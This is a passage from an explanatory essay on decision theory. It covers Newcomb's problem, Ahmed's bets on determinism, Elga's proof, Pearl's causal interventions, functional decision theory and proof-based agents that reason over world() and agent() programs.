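- *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 for taking both, which equals *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

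| Probability that the closed box is full | Only the closed box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more in every row, as it would for an agent who knew what was in the closed box. The formula also never divides by the probability of an act, so an agent can evaluate an option she is certain she won't take. However, it assumes that each option has a definite outcome that would result, and this assumption fails for the untossed coin. Lewis and James Joyce later produced versions that allow for chance.

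Philosophers usually classify Gibbard and Harper's rule as a form of causal decision theory, although it doesn't mention causes. Kment shows why this matters with an example in which you and Mary each have a button that makes the world better. Only the first press has any effect, and if you don't press your button by eight o'clock, Mary will certainly press hers soon afterward. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, but the world would improve even if you didn't press it. If you don't care who gets the credit, you have no reason to press it, and Gibbard and Harper's formula ranks pressing no higher than not pressing.

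Hedden argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that a theory based on counterfactuals is a better rival to causal decision theory, rather than a version of it. Besides cases like the button, he points to acts that constitute a good outcome instead of causing it. He also points to determinism, under which the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, even though she can't cause either to be different.

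### A bet on the distant past

That consequence of determinism is harmless when a walker is thinking about umbrellas. But McNamara points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that one can easily turn it into a counterexample to the counterfactual version of causal decision theory.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed did so with a pair of bets. In the example from Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Suzie believes in determinism and must either raise or lower her hand. She accepts one bet on a proposition P by raising it and a different bet on P by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand.

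| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand | $1 | −$10 |

Let *p* be her probability that P is true. If she moved differently, a small miracle would occur just beforehand and the world of 10 million BC would be the same, so P would have the same truth value. Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore gives 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 for raising her hand and *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10 for lowering it. Raising it is better by $9 whatever *p* is.

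But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. A bookmaker could repeat the bet and win a dollar from her each time she raised her hand. To win the $10, she would have to raise her hand when the past and the laws of nature had determined that she would lower it, so Ahmed describes raising it as a bet against the laws. The evidential formula gives −1 for raising her hand and 1 for lowering it, so lowering it ranks higher, as Ahmed thinks it should.

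A causal decision theorist might say that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where agents who take both boxes also end up poorer. In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even then, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and pubs, said she should lower her hand. He adds that it would be very strange to believe in perfect predictors who hand out boxes of money, whereas some of his close friends believe in determinism.

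Schwarz doesn't share the intuition. He thinks Ahmed makes it easier to accept by first presenting P as the claim that the past is such as to cause Suzie to lower her hand. It isn't clear that this claim is outside her control, since it implies something about what she will do now. The exact version avoids this problem because its truth depends only on how the world was in 10 million BC, but few people have reliable intuitions about such a complicated proposition.

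### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other bet is simpler. An agent is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true and must either affirm it or deny it. She cares only about speaking the truth, and gets 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Surely she should affirm it. With Lewis's ranking, though, the counterfactual formula never favors affirming:

| Her situation | If she affirmed it | If she denied it |
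|---|---|---|
| The theory is true and she is going to affirm it | 1 | 1 |
| The theory is true and she is going to deny it | 0 | 0 |
| The theory is false | 0 | 1 |

The surprising entry is in the top right. The theory is true and the agent is going to affirm it, so if she had denied it, a small miracle would have happened first. But the theory allows no exceptions. It would therefore have been false, and her denial would have been correct. By the same reasoning, if she is actually going to deny a true theory, affirming it would have made it false. (The bottom row assumes that a false theory would still have been false if she had answered differently.)

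Suppose she is 90% sure of the theory and, if it is true, equally likely to affirm or deny it. Affirming it scores 0.45 and denying it scores 0.55. Denying it always scores higher, by the probability that the theory is false, so the formula recommends denial even to someone who is 99.9% sure. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz observes that anyone who follows this advice signals something she is confident is false.

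Some philosophers reject Lewis's small miracles, which cause the trouble here. They hold that if Suzie had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different all the way back. This view gives the right answer to both of Ahmed's bets, but the wrong answer to a third bet, which Kment describes. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's, but the proposition is that the laws and yesterday's *actual* state together determine that she will lower her hand. If she moved differently, yesterday's state would have been different, but the proposition would still refer to the actual one. Its truth value wouldn't change, so raising her hand again comes out better by $9.

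### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that this problem extends beyond Lewis's ranking to any theory that adjusts the agent's probabilities for the supposition that she does A and then averages the utilities. Both formulas in this section work this way.

Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent considers more likely than not. Let H say that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, according to D, leads to her raising her hand now. Consider two problems in which she can raise her hand or keep it down:

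- In the bet on the laws, raising her hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. She should raise it.
- In "Newcomb on the past", she gets a large prize M if H is true, whatever she does, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down. She can't affect 1900, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should keep it down.

The letters below stand for her adjusted probabilities. The zeros mark combinations that contradict themselves.

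| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

To affirm D, she needs D to be likelier, supposing she raises her hand, than not-D is, supposing she keeps it down. That means *a* > *d* + *f*. To keep her hand down for every M and T, she needs *a* + *b* ≤ *d*, because if H were likelier supposing she raised her hand, a large enough M would make it worth raising. Together these give

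*a* > *d* + *f* ≥ *d* ≥ *a* + *b* ≥ *a*,

which is impossible.

Elga showed that the agent can't hold both the past and the laws fixed, although she can affect neither. If H and D keep the same probabilities on either supposition, then *a* + *b* = *d* and *a* = *e*. The bottom row adds up to 1, so 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1 and *a* is at most 1/2. But on this assumption *a* is her probability for D, which was supposed to be more than 1/2.

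So a causal decision theorist has to give up one of three things: affirming the theory she believes, taking both boxes in every problem like Newcomb's, or this way of calculating. Elga considers each defensible and wishes he didn't have to choose.

### Refusing to call it a decision

Some causal decision theorists deny that Suzie has a decision to make. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both actions are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) point out in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that this threatens to rule out every choice a believer in determinism makes. In Joyce's more careful version, the walker's columns can be "rain" and "no rain", which leave her choice open, but Suzie's columns have to include what the past determines, because her payoffs depend on it.

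Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about determinism should stop Suzie from having a choice. They also describe a predetermined case in which Barbara and Ian face the same two options but disagree about the past. Barbara would almost certainly lose $100 if she took one of the options, while Ian would almost certainly gain $200 if he took it. It would be strange if neither of them could use decision theory to choose.

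Ahmed adds that the problem doesn't require strict determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy and some ancient fact Q is a sign that Suzie will lower her hand, so that her movement fits the sign 80% of the time. Raising her hand pays $3 if Q is true and costs $1 if it is false. Lowering it pays $1 if Q is true and costs $3 if it is false. Raising it is $2 better in either case, but hand-raisers lose 20 cents on average and hand-lowerers gain 20 cents. But this version is a weaker example because it is an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor, in which a committed two-boxer can comfortably raise her hand.

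### Leaving out the miracles

Sandgren and Williamson propose Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent crosses out any cell of the table that she is certain would require a broken law, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining cells in each row so that they add up to 1, and calculates as before. Suzie crosses out the $10 and the −$10. This leaves −$1 for raising her hand and $1 for lowering it, so she lowers it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent normally isn't certain that any cell would require a broken law, so she still takes both boxes.

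The drawback is that a counterfactual can be true and still not count. If P is true, Suzie would win $10 by raising her hand, but under the theory she should ignore this because trying to win that way is wishful thinking. "Should" then depends on a list of excluded outcomes as well as on what would happen. It is also unclear how sure she must be that a cell requires a broken law before she excludes it. If she is only 99% sure, a rule that requires certainty keeps the cell, and she raises her hand after all. A lower threshold would avoid this, but wherever it is set, a tiny change in her confidence could reverse the advice. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory can recommend both boxes in every Newcomb problem, as its inventors hope.

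The theory doesn't solve the bet on the laws by itself. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest two repairs. One adds impossible worlds, so that a world can keep our past and our laws and still contain an act that they rule out. The other redescribes the bet with terms that refer to the same thing in every world. Kment objects that the two bets then need separate solutions, and he offers a case that he thinks defeats them all. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or yesterday's coin landed heads, and by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, she can win only if the coin landed heads, and if she lowers it, she wins if the coin landed tails. The coin had a 60% chance of landing tails, so she should lower her hand, but Kment calculates that Williamson and Sandgren's theory implies that she should raise it.

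### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment proposes instead evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with everything the agent's decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she assumes that nothing has determined that she will lower it. On that assumption, P is false and she loses $1 by raising her hand.

The result is a mixture of the two formulas. An agent who is certain of determinism should use the evidential formula, and one who is certain that nothing determines her choice should use the counterfactual one. An agent who is unsure should use a weighted average of the two. In Newcomb's problem, a convinced determinist therefore takes only the closed box.

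Kment accepts two consequences that other people may not. First, he gives up the principle that an agent should always take the option that does better regardless of the facts she can't influence, which was the basis of the best-known argument for taking both boxes. Second, his advice can change abruptly after a small change in the agent's beliefs. Suppose the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the agent thinks earlier events give her choice a 99.99% chance but don't determine it. Taking only the closed box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, so she should take both. If she becomes certain that earlier events determine her choice, the values become $990,000 and $11,000, and she should take only the closed box. Kment replies that this is reasonable, because what she should assume about the box also changes abruptly.

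The mixture heavily favors taking one box. Suppose the predictor is equally reliable with or without determinism, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Under Kment's formula, she should then take only the closed box even if she gives determinism just a 1% chance, because she might gain $979,000 if determinism is true and loses only $1,000 if it isn't. A two-boxer who accepts the theory to handle the Suzie case may therefore have to give up two-boxing.

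Kment also sometimes recommends denying a theory the agent believes. Suppose there are three possibilities:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| The theory is true and she is bound to deny it | 60% |
| The theory is true and she is bound to affirm it | 10% |
| The theory is false and she could do either | 30% |

To evaluate affirming the theory, she sets aside the 60%, which leaves a probability of 10/40, or 1/4, that it is true. To evaluate denying it, she sets aside the 10%, which leaves a probability of 30/90, or 1/3, that it is false. So she should deny a theory she is 70% sure of. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but accepting it means giving up part of the judgment that made Ahmed's bet on the laws convincing.

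### The bus to Secaucus

Fusco defends causal decision theory by questioning the premise in Elga's proof that one set of probabilities applies to both problems. An agent's expectations about her own choice may shift as she thinks about the prizes on offer.

In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. If you start out 75% sure that you will stay, the counterfactual formula values staying at 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going at 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. Staying looks better, so you become more confident that you will stay, which makes staying look better still, until you are certain you will stay. In a Newcomb problem where going to Secaucus was always worth $5 more, you would start with the same probabilities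 but become certain that you would go.

An agent could likewise start both of Elga's problems with the same probabilities and end with different ones, so she could affirm her theory in one and keep her hand down in the other without contradiction. If she faces both problems at once with the same hand, the prizes add up. Keeping her hand down is then always better only if T is larger than the prize for telling the truth. Otherwise, a causal decision theorist can recommend either act.

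This keeps the two verdicts but allows an agent's beliefs to depend on what she is offered. The advice also depends on where she started. In the first New Jersey problem, the standard version leaves her in Hoboken with $10, although people who go to Secaucus collect $15. Fusco prefers a more permissive version, which allows the trip to Secaucus without requiring it. A programmer would still have to decide what the program does when the theory permits both choices.

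### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow keeps both the laws and the initial conditions fixed, and gives up the principle that whatever they jointly guarantee would also have been the case. Elga's second result shows that this causes a problem in decisions, because no single set of probabilities can hold both the past and the laws fixed for someone who thinks a deterministic theory is more likely than not.

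Schwarz explains how the theory works and says he isn't convinced. Gallow uses a causal model, which represents only some of the facts, and changes the agent's choice within it, rather than looking for a nearest world in which everything is settled.

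## "Would" as an intervention in a causal model

A causal model describes a few facts and how they influence one another, so a program can use one without comparing entire histories of the universe. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known kind. In 2009, Salamon treated it as perhaps the best formal method for computing a "would", and showed that a decision theorist who uses it must still make an important choice.

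### Variables, arrows and surgery

Pearl's models have the following parts:

- variables, such as the season or whether the sun is shining;
- arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences, with no loops;
- a probability table for each variable, which depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it.

To find the probability of a complete state of affairs, we multiply one entry from each table:

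P(*v*₁, ..., *v*ₙ) = Π P(*v*ᵢ | parents of *v*ᵢ).

Salamon's example is a beach. The season influences the sunshine, and the sunshine and the day of the week influence the number of visitors. She gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Half of all days fall in summer and half in winter. The sun shines on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. The chance that the beach is crowded is as follows:

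| | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 40% | 10% |
| Weekend | 90% | 20% |

The operation do(X = *x*) sets the variable X to the value *x*, cuts the arrows pointing into X and leaves every other table unchanged. Pearl calls this a "mini-surgery" in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*. To find out whether more people would have come to the beach if last Wednesday had been sunny, Salamon sets the day to Wednesday and the weather to sunny, and ignores the season. With these numbers, the chance of a crowd is 40% in sunny weather and 10% in cloudy weather.

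Observing an event can support different conclusions from causing it. Someone who has lost track of the season and sees the sun should conclude that it is probably summer. Sunny summer days make up 40% of the year and sunny winter days 10%, so P(summer | sunny) = 0.4/0.5 = 80%. But if a machine had cleared the clouds, the sunshine would not be evidence about the season, so P(summer | do(sunny)) is just the prior probability of summer, 50%.

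In Salamon's model, a crowd is equally likely whether we see that it is sunny or make it sunny, because the season affects the crowd only through the weather. Suppose we add an arrow from the season to the crowd, because the sea is cold in winter. Suppose also that on weekdays the beach is crowded on 60% of sunny summer days, 20% of cloudy summer days, 10% of sunny winter days and no cloudy winter days.

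| Weekday weather | Chance of a crowd if we see this weather | Chance of a crowd if we produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% |
| Cloudy | 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0% = 4% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10% |

An ice cream seller considering paying someone to clear the clouds should expect this to raise the chance of a crowd by 25 percentage points, not 46. Pearl gives other examples of the same mistake, such as patients avoiding the doctor to reduce the chance that they are seriously ill.

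His general formula is short. Let *z* stand for the variables that X doesn't affect and *y* for those it might. Then

P(*x*, *y*, *z* | do(X = *x*)) = P(*x*, *y*, *z*) / P(*x* | *z*).

The division removes X's table from the product. For example, sunny winter days make up 10% of all days, and dividing by the 20% chance of sun in winter gives 50%, the share they would make up if the sun shone all winter. Pearl also showed that a nearest-world theory gives the same formula if worlds with the same past count as equally similar.

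An intervention has to set a variable to a definite value. Pearl imagines diners who have had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 and wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, 10% to restaurant 2 and 10% to restaurant 3. These percentages don't determine where the diners would have gone instead. They might have had an even chance of ending up at restaurant 2 or 3. But suppose one driver in ten takes everybody to restaurant 3, and the others only ever go to 1 or 2. If those others switched to restaurant 2, the diners would have had a 90% chance of ending up there. The method therefore can't yet evaluate "either of the other two" as an option.

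### Aspirin and a drug trial

A commenter on Salamon's essay objected that she had described interventions, whereas Pearl uses the word "counterfactual" for something else. "I am about to take an aspirin. Will my headache go away?" is a question about an intervention. "I took an aspirin and my headache is gone. Would I still have it if I hadn't?" is about a counterfactual, because it combines what actually happened with a different action. Pearl answers such questions in three steps:

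1. Update the probabilities of the background conditions on everything that actually happened.
2. Intervene to set the action to its alternative value.
3. Predict the result, using the updated background conditions.

Suppose that 30% of headaches stop within an hour with or without aspirin, 50% stop only with aspirin, and 20% continue either way. (These figures are also invented, and people take aspirin equally often for each kind.) Before deciding, a patient has a 70% chance of still having her headache in an hour if she takes nothing. If she takes an aspirin and the headache stops, she can rule out the third kind. The other two kinds remain in the ratio 3 to 5, so the chance that she would still have had the headache without the aspirin is 5/8, or 62.5%.

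An agent choosing its next action can usually manage with interventions, because it hasn't yet seen how the action turned out. The three steps also require more information. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) shows this with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing to anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. Both models fit the trial equally well, but they differ on the patients who took the drug and lived. In the first model, none of those patients would have died without it, and in the second, one in nine would have.

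Mueller and Pearl think this difference should matter to a patient who is considering the drug for pain relief. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), a reply to Pearl and his collaborators, calls their approach "dangerously misguided" and contrasts it with traditional statistical decision theory. If the patient cares only about pain and survival, the traditional theory seems right about her immediate choice, since her chance of dying is 10% either way. But if the second model is correct, she has good reason to look for signs of which group she is in. Mueller and Pearl point out that ordinary medical records can help decide between the models. If everyone who was free to choose survived, the patients must somehow have avoided a real danger, so the first model is wrong.

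### Which variable is the choice?

Even with a correct model, a programmer must decide which variable to set when the agent considers an option. Salamon described three candidates and tried each on Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, one option, used in causal decision theory, is to intervene on the physical act of taking one box or both. The agent's predisposition influences both her act and the prediction, but setting the act cuts the arrow from her predisposition to the act. The act then doesn't affect what is in the closed box, so the agent takes both.

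Another candidate for the intervention is the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and her movements. This circuitry produces her act, and the predictor scanned it, so arrows run from it to both the act and the prediction. Setting it therefore changes the prediction too. As in the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

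The last candidate is the output of the abstract algorithm that the circuitry carries out. Salamon called this a "Platonic mathematical computation". The predictor worked out the result of the same computation, so arrows run from the output to both the prediction and the act. The values are the same as before, so the agent again takes one box.

Unlike in evidential decision theory, these values depend on how the prediction was made. Another commenter proposed a predictor that looks only at a colored dot on the agent's forehead. In every past case, people with red dots had a brain defect that made them answer "one box" to every question, while people with blue dots had healthy brains and took both boxes. This predictor could have an excellent record without examining anyone's reasoning. If no arrow runs from the agent's algorithm to the dot, she should take both boxes.

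The commenter expected all of Salamon's agents to take both boxes. Salamon replied that an agent that sets its inner workings might still take one box if its model went back to a time before the predictor adopted the rule about dots. The predictor might have adopted a different rule if agents like this one had worked differently. A programmer who chooses inner workings as the variable therefore also has to specify when the change occurs.

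### A distant copy

To separate the inner workings from the algorithm, Salamon used a prisoner's dilemma played once against a distant agent. The other agent runs the same algorithm but can't scan the first one's brain. Yudkowsky and Soares give payoffs for a similar game between psychological twins in separate rooms:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
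| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Changing her circuitry has no physical effect on the distant agent, and whatever that agent does, she gets $1,000 more by defecting. So an agent that sets its inner workings will defect. If both agents reason this way, each gets $1,000.

Setting the output of the shared algorithm changes what both agents do. Cooperation is then worth $1,000,000 and defection $1,000, so she cooperates.

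She doesn't need to be sure that the other agent runs her algorithm. Let *r* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise its choice is independent of hers. Cooperating is then better by 1,000,000*r* − 1,000, whatever the chance that an unrelated agent would cooperate. With these payoffs she should cooperate whenever *r* is above 0.1%.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the difference to two meanings of changing an agent's decision rule. Suppose both agents compile their rules from identical source code. We could change the compiled result on one machine, which would not affect the other agent. The paper calls this a physical intervention. We could instead suppose that the code compiles differently everywhere, which the paper calls a logical intervention.

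### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky had already suggested the algorithm's output as the variable to set. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he advised agents to choose as though they controlled the output of the abstract computation they carry out. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presents the theory as an extension of causal networks that also represents uncertainty about computations with correlated results, including the agent's own decision. According to a LessWrong reference page also called *Timeless Decision Theory*, functional decision theory has since replaced the theory.

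To explain the idea behind functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one displays 7,336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, because both depend on the same sum. The calculators might also both happen to be pink, but if someone in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Functional decision theory keeps the first kind of connection when the agent imagines a different choice, and ignores the second. Its formula differs from that of causal decision theory only in the variable it sets:

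- Causal decision theory: EU(*a*) = Σ P(O | do(act = *a*)) × u(O).
- Functional decision theory: EU(*a*) = Σ P(O | do(output of my decision algorithm = *a*)) × u(O).

The model has to contain a variable for the output of the procedure that is using the model. This circularity is harmless because the agent can reason about the output by name before knowing its value.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate their theory from the evidential one with a case of blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of the following holds:

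- there are no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter;
- there are termites, and she won't pay.

Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But no arrow runs from her algorithm to the termites. If the chance of termites was 10%, the output "refuse" has an expected cost of $100,000, and "pay" has an expected cost of $100,900, because she also pays $1,000 in the 90% of cases without termites. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, as does causal decision theory.

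The theory also treats observations unusually. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, an agent who sees the million takes both boxes. Under functional decision theory, the agent sets the variable "my output on seeing a full box", which also influences whether the box is full, and takes only the million. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that agents who follow this policy can expect $990,010, while agents who always take both boxes can expect $11,000. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, calls verdicts of this kind highly counterintuitive, since the agent can see the money she is leaving behind.

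MacDermott and colleagues show that this verdict doesn't depend on abstract algorithms. An agent that sets its physical decision rule, without first updating on what it sees, gives the same answer. The distant copy is where the two come apart:

| Variable the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Distant copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Its physical decision rule | one box | one box | defect |
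| The output of its algorithm | one box | one box | cooperate |

### When the hardware fails

A commenter on Salamon's essay asked what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit in the agent's memory. The ray can make the machine depart from the mathematical function it is supposed to compute, but it can't change the function.

Another commenter answered that Pearl's models already allow for this, because every variable has an unstated error term. Suppose that 1% of the time the agent's body does the opposite of what the algorithm outputs, and that these errors don't affect the prediction. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the output "one box" is then worth $990,010 instead of $990,000, because the agent occasionally takes the extra $1,000 by accident. The output "both boxes" is worth $10,990 instead of $11,000, so the recommendation doesn't change.

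The first commenter considered a harder case, in which the agent is wrong about which algorithm it is running. An early fault might change its program slightly, so that it no longer matches the predictor's copy. The agent then doesn't know which variable its decision sets. The commenter tentatively suggested performing the surgery on each candidate variable and weighting the results by the probability that it is the right one. This seems workable when there are few candidates, but someone still has to identify them.

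### When two systems run the same algorithm

One commenter said that "platonic computation" was starting to sound like "phlogiston". A calculation on a computer happens somewhere, but it is hard to say where the computation shared by the agent and the predictor happens. A participant in the same discussion said that we can call two plants similar without believing that both copy an ideal plant. On this view, the model should directly relate the physical processes in the agent and the predictor.

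There is also no general method for deciding whether two programs give the same output for every input. If "the same algorithm" means identical code, an agent whose code contains one extra blank line doesn't count as a copy. If it means the same output for every input, two agents that differ only in how they play chess don't count as copies in a prisoner's dilemma.

A defender can reply that the agent needs only some probability that the other's choice depends on the same computation as hers, and that the 0.1% threshold is easy to reach. This reply works better for copies of a program than for people, who may make the same choice for unrelated reasons. One participant noted that most people who have studied the prisoner's dilemma learned that they should defect, and that those who cooperate by instinct are acting out of honor, which is a different algorithm. Two people can therefore both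 cooperate without either choice depending on the other's reasoning.

### Drawing arrows from a mathematical fact

The most serious objection is that nobody has a method for drawing the arrows that lead out of an algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula takes the finished graph as an input. The surgery is then as mechanical as it was in the beach example, but whoever drew the graph has already had to decide what would change if the algorithm's output were different, which is the question in dispute.

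Experiments can test the arrows in Pearl's causal models. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an experimenter could randomly assign acts to agents facing the same problem and record each agent's payoff, provided that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. She could assign physical decision rules in the same way. But she couldn't make 6,288 + 1,048 equal a different number in a random half of cases. Likewise, if an algorithm outputs "cooperate" for a given input, it does so in every possible world, so "if it had output 'defect'" is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "if" part is mathematically impossible.

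Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. Both abilities are some evidence that useful rules of thumb exist. But nobody has written these rules down, so they don't provide what Salamon wanted, an account exact enough to build into a circuit.

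Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid the impossibility. When the winning number is 7, "if 7 had been even" describes something impossible, but "if the winning number had been even" describes something possible, because another number could have won. Similarly, "if my algorithm had output 'one box'" can describe a case where the agent has a different algorithm. Few people know what their algorithm is, so this reading fits their uncertainty. It also gives the intended answer in Newcomb's problem, since a predictor who had examined a different algorithm would have made a different prediction.

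The distant copy is harder to handle this way. If she had run a different algorithm, the copy might well have kept running the old one, and then she should defect. Kocurek's reading seems to bring back Salamon's second candidate, the agent's inner workings. He also accepts that this reading may not be available to an artificial agent that can read its own source code and is certain which function it computes. The theory was originally developed for such agents.

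MacDermott and colleagues suggest a substitute that needs no arrows. The agent calculates how likely each outcome is *given* that the agent follows a certain decision rule, without updating on what it has seen. It could estimate these probabilities just by watching similar agents, and it would cooperate with its distant copy. They think the substitute departs from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers suspect are not well defined. The dot on the forehead may be one of them. Taking one box is good evidence of a red dot, so the substitute recommends one box, unless the agent can tell from her own reasoning that she doesn't have the defect.

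## "Would" as what can be proved from the agent's output

Functional decision theory needs a causal graph with arrows leading out of an algorithm's output, and nobody has a general method for drawing them. If the world is a computer program that runs the agent as a subroutine, the arrows may be unnecessary. The world's code determines how the result depends on the agent's output, and given enough time, a reasoner can work out this dependence by proof. On this account, "if the agent did A, it would get U" means that there is a proof of "if the agent's output is A, the world's output is U".

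### Two programs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The program agent() returns a whole number that stands for an action, and the program world() calls agent() and returns a utility. Both are deterministic, and the agent has the source code of both, so it isn't missing any information.

Here is his version of Newcomb's problem, slightly reworded, with 1 for taking only the closed box and 2 for taking both:

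```
world():
    open_box   = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    return closed_box + (open_box if agent() == 2, otherwise 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent decides as follows:

1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.
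2. It notes each proof of a statement of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
3. It returns the A that comes with the largest U.

If we put 1 in place of agent(), the closed box contains 1,000,000 and nothing is added. If we put in 2, the closed box is empty and the total is 1,000. Each proof takes a few lines and doesn't use the agent's code. The agent therefore returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

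Nobody had to tell the agent which part of world() was the predictor. If the predictor ran a different program that provably returns the same number, a longer proof would give the same result. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage over the graph, because the search for proofs also locates the agent's copies. An extra blank line in a copy's code no longer matters, although some pairs of equivalent programs will have no proof of equivalence short enough for the agent to find.

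The account also improves on the program that hummed on the doormat, whose list and numbers could be anything. An option is now a number that agent() can return, and the code of world() determines its score. Labeling the number 7 "stop the rain" would not change its score, which is whatever world() returns when agent() returns 7.

### Why the false premises do no harm

The agent returns 1, so the statement "agent() = 2" is false. We can prove this by running the program and writing down every step. From that proof, we can prove any statement of the form "if agent() = 2, then ...", including "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000". If the agent had found a proof of that statement, it would have taken both boxes.

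A commenter on Slepnev's essay explained step by step why this can't happen. The argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and that the length limit leaves room for a few extra lines. Let *x* be the action the agent returns and *y* the other one.

1. "agent() = *x*" is true, and we can prove it by running the program. If the agent had found two different utilities for *x*, we could prove that world() returns two different numbers, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. So the agent found at most one utility for *x*.
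2. Suppose it found two different utilities for *y*. Then *y* leads to a contradiction, and a few more lines would prove that *y* yields any utility we like, including one larger than *x*'s. The agent would have found that proof and returned *y*, but it returned *x*. So it found at most one utility for *y*.
3. The code of world() gives 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. By the first two steps, the agent found no other utilities, so *x* is 1.

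The proof that the agent doesn't take both boxes exists, but it must be too long for the agent to find.

The agent can't go through these three steps itself to conclude that it will return 1, because the steps rely on Peano arithmetic being consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a system of this kind can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

This ignorance turns out to be necessary. Another commenter tried to simplify the construction by adding an axiom that the agent never takes an action if another yields more. Nesov objected that an agent able to work out its own decision can find a bad argument for any decision. For a choice between $5 and $10, the trouble starts immediately:

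- Taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10, so by the new axiom the agent doesn't take the $5.
- Since it doesn't take the $5, the statement "if it takes the $5, it gets $1,000,000" is true.
- A million is more than 10, so by the same axiom the agent doesn't take the $10 either.
- But it has to take one of them.

The rule for choosing therefore has to be something that the agent follows, not something that it assumes in its proofs.

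### True statements that mislead

Searching for proofs is slow, and one might want to replace it with a source of reliable opinions about the same statements. A third commenter showed that reliability isn't enough. Suppose world() returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An "evil" adviser is 99% confident of two statements:

- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 5.

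The agent prefers 5 to 1, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. This makes both statements true. The first is true because its "if" part is false, as with the butter that nobody heated, and the second follows from the code. The adviser has made the agent lose 995 without saying anything false.

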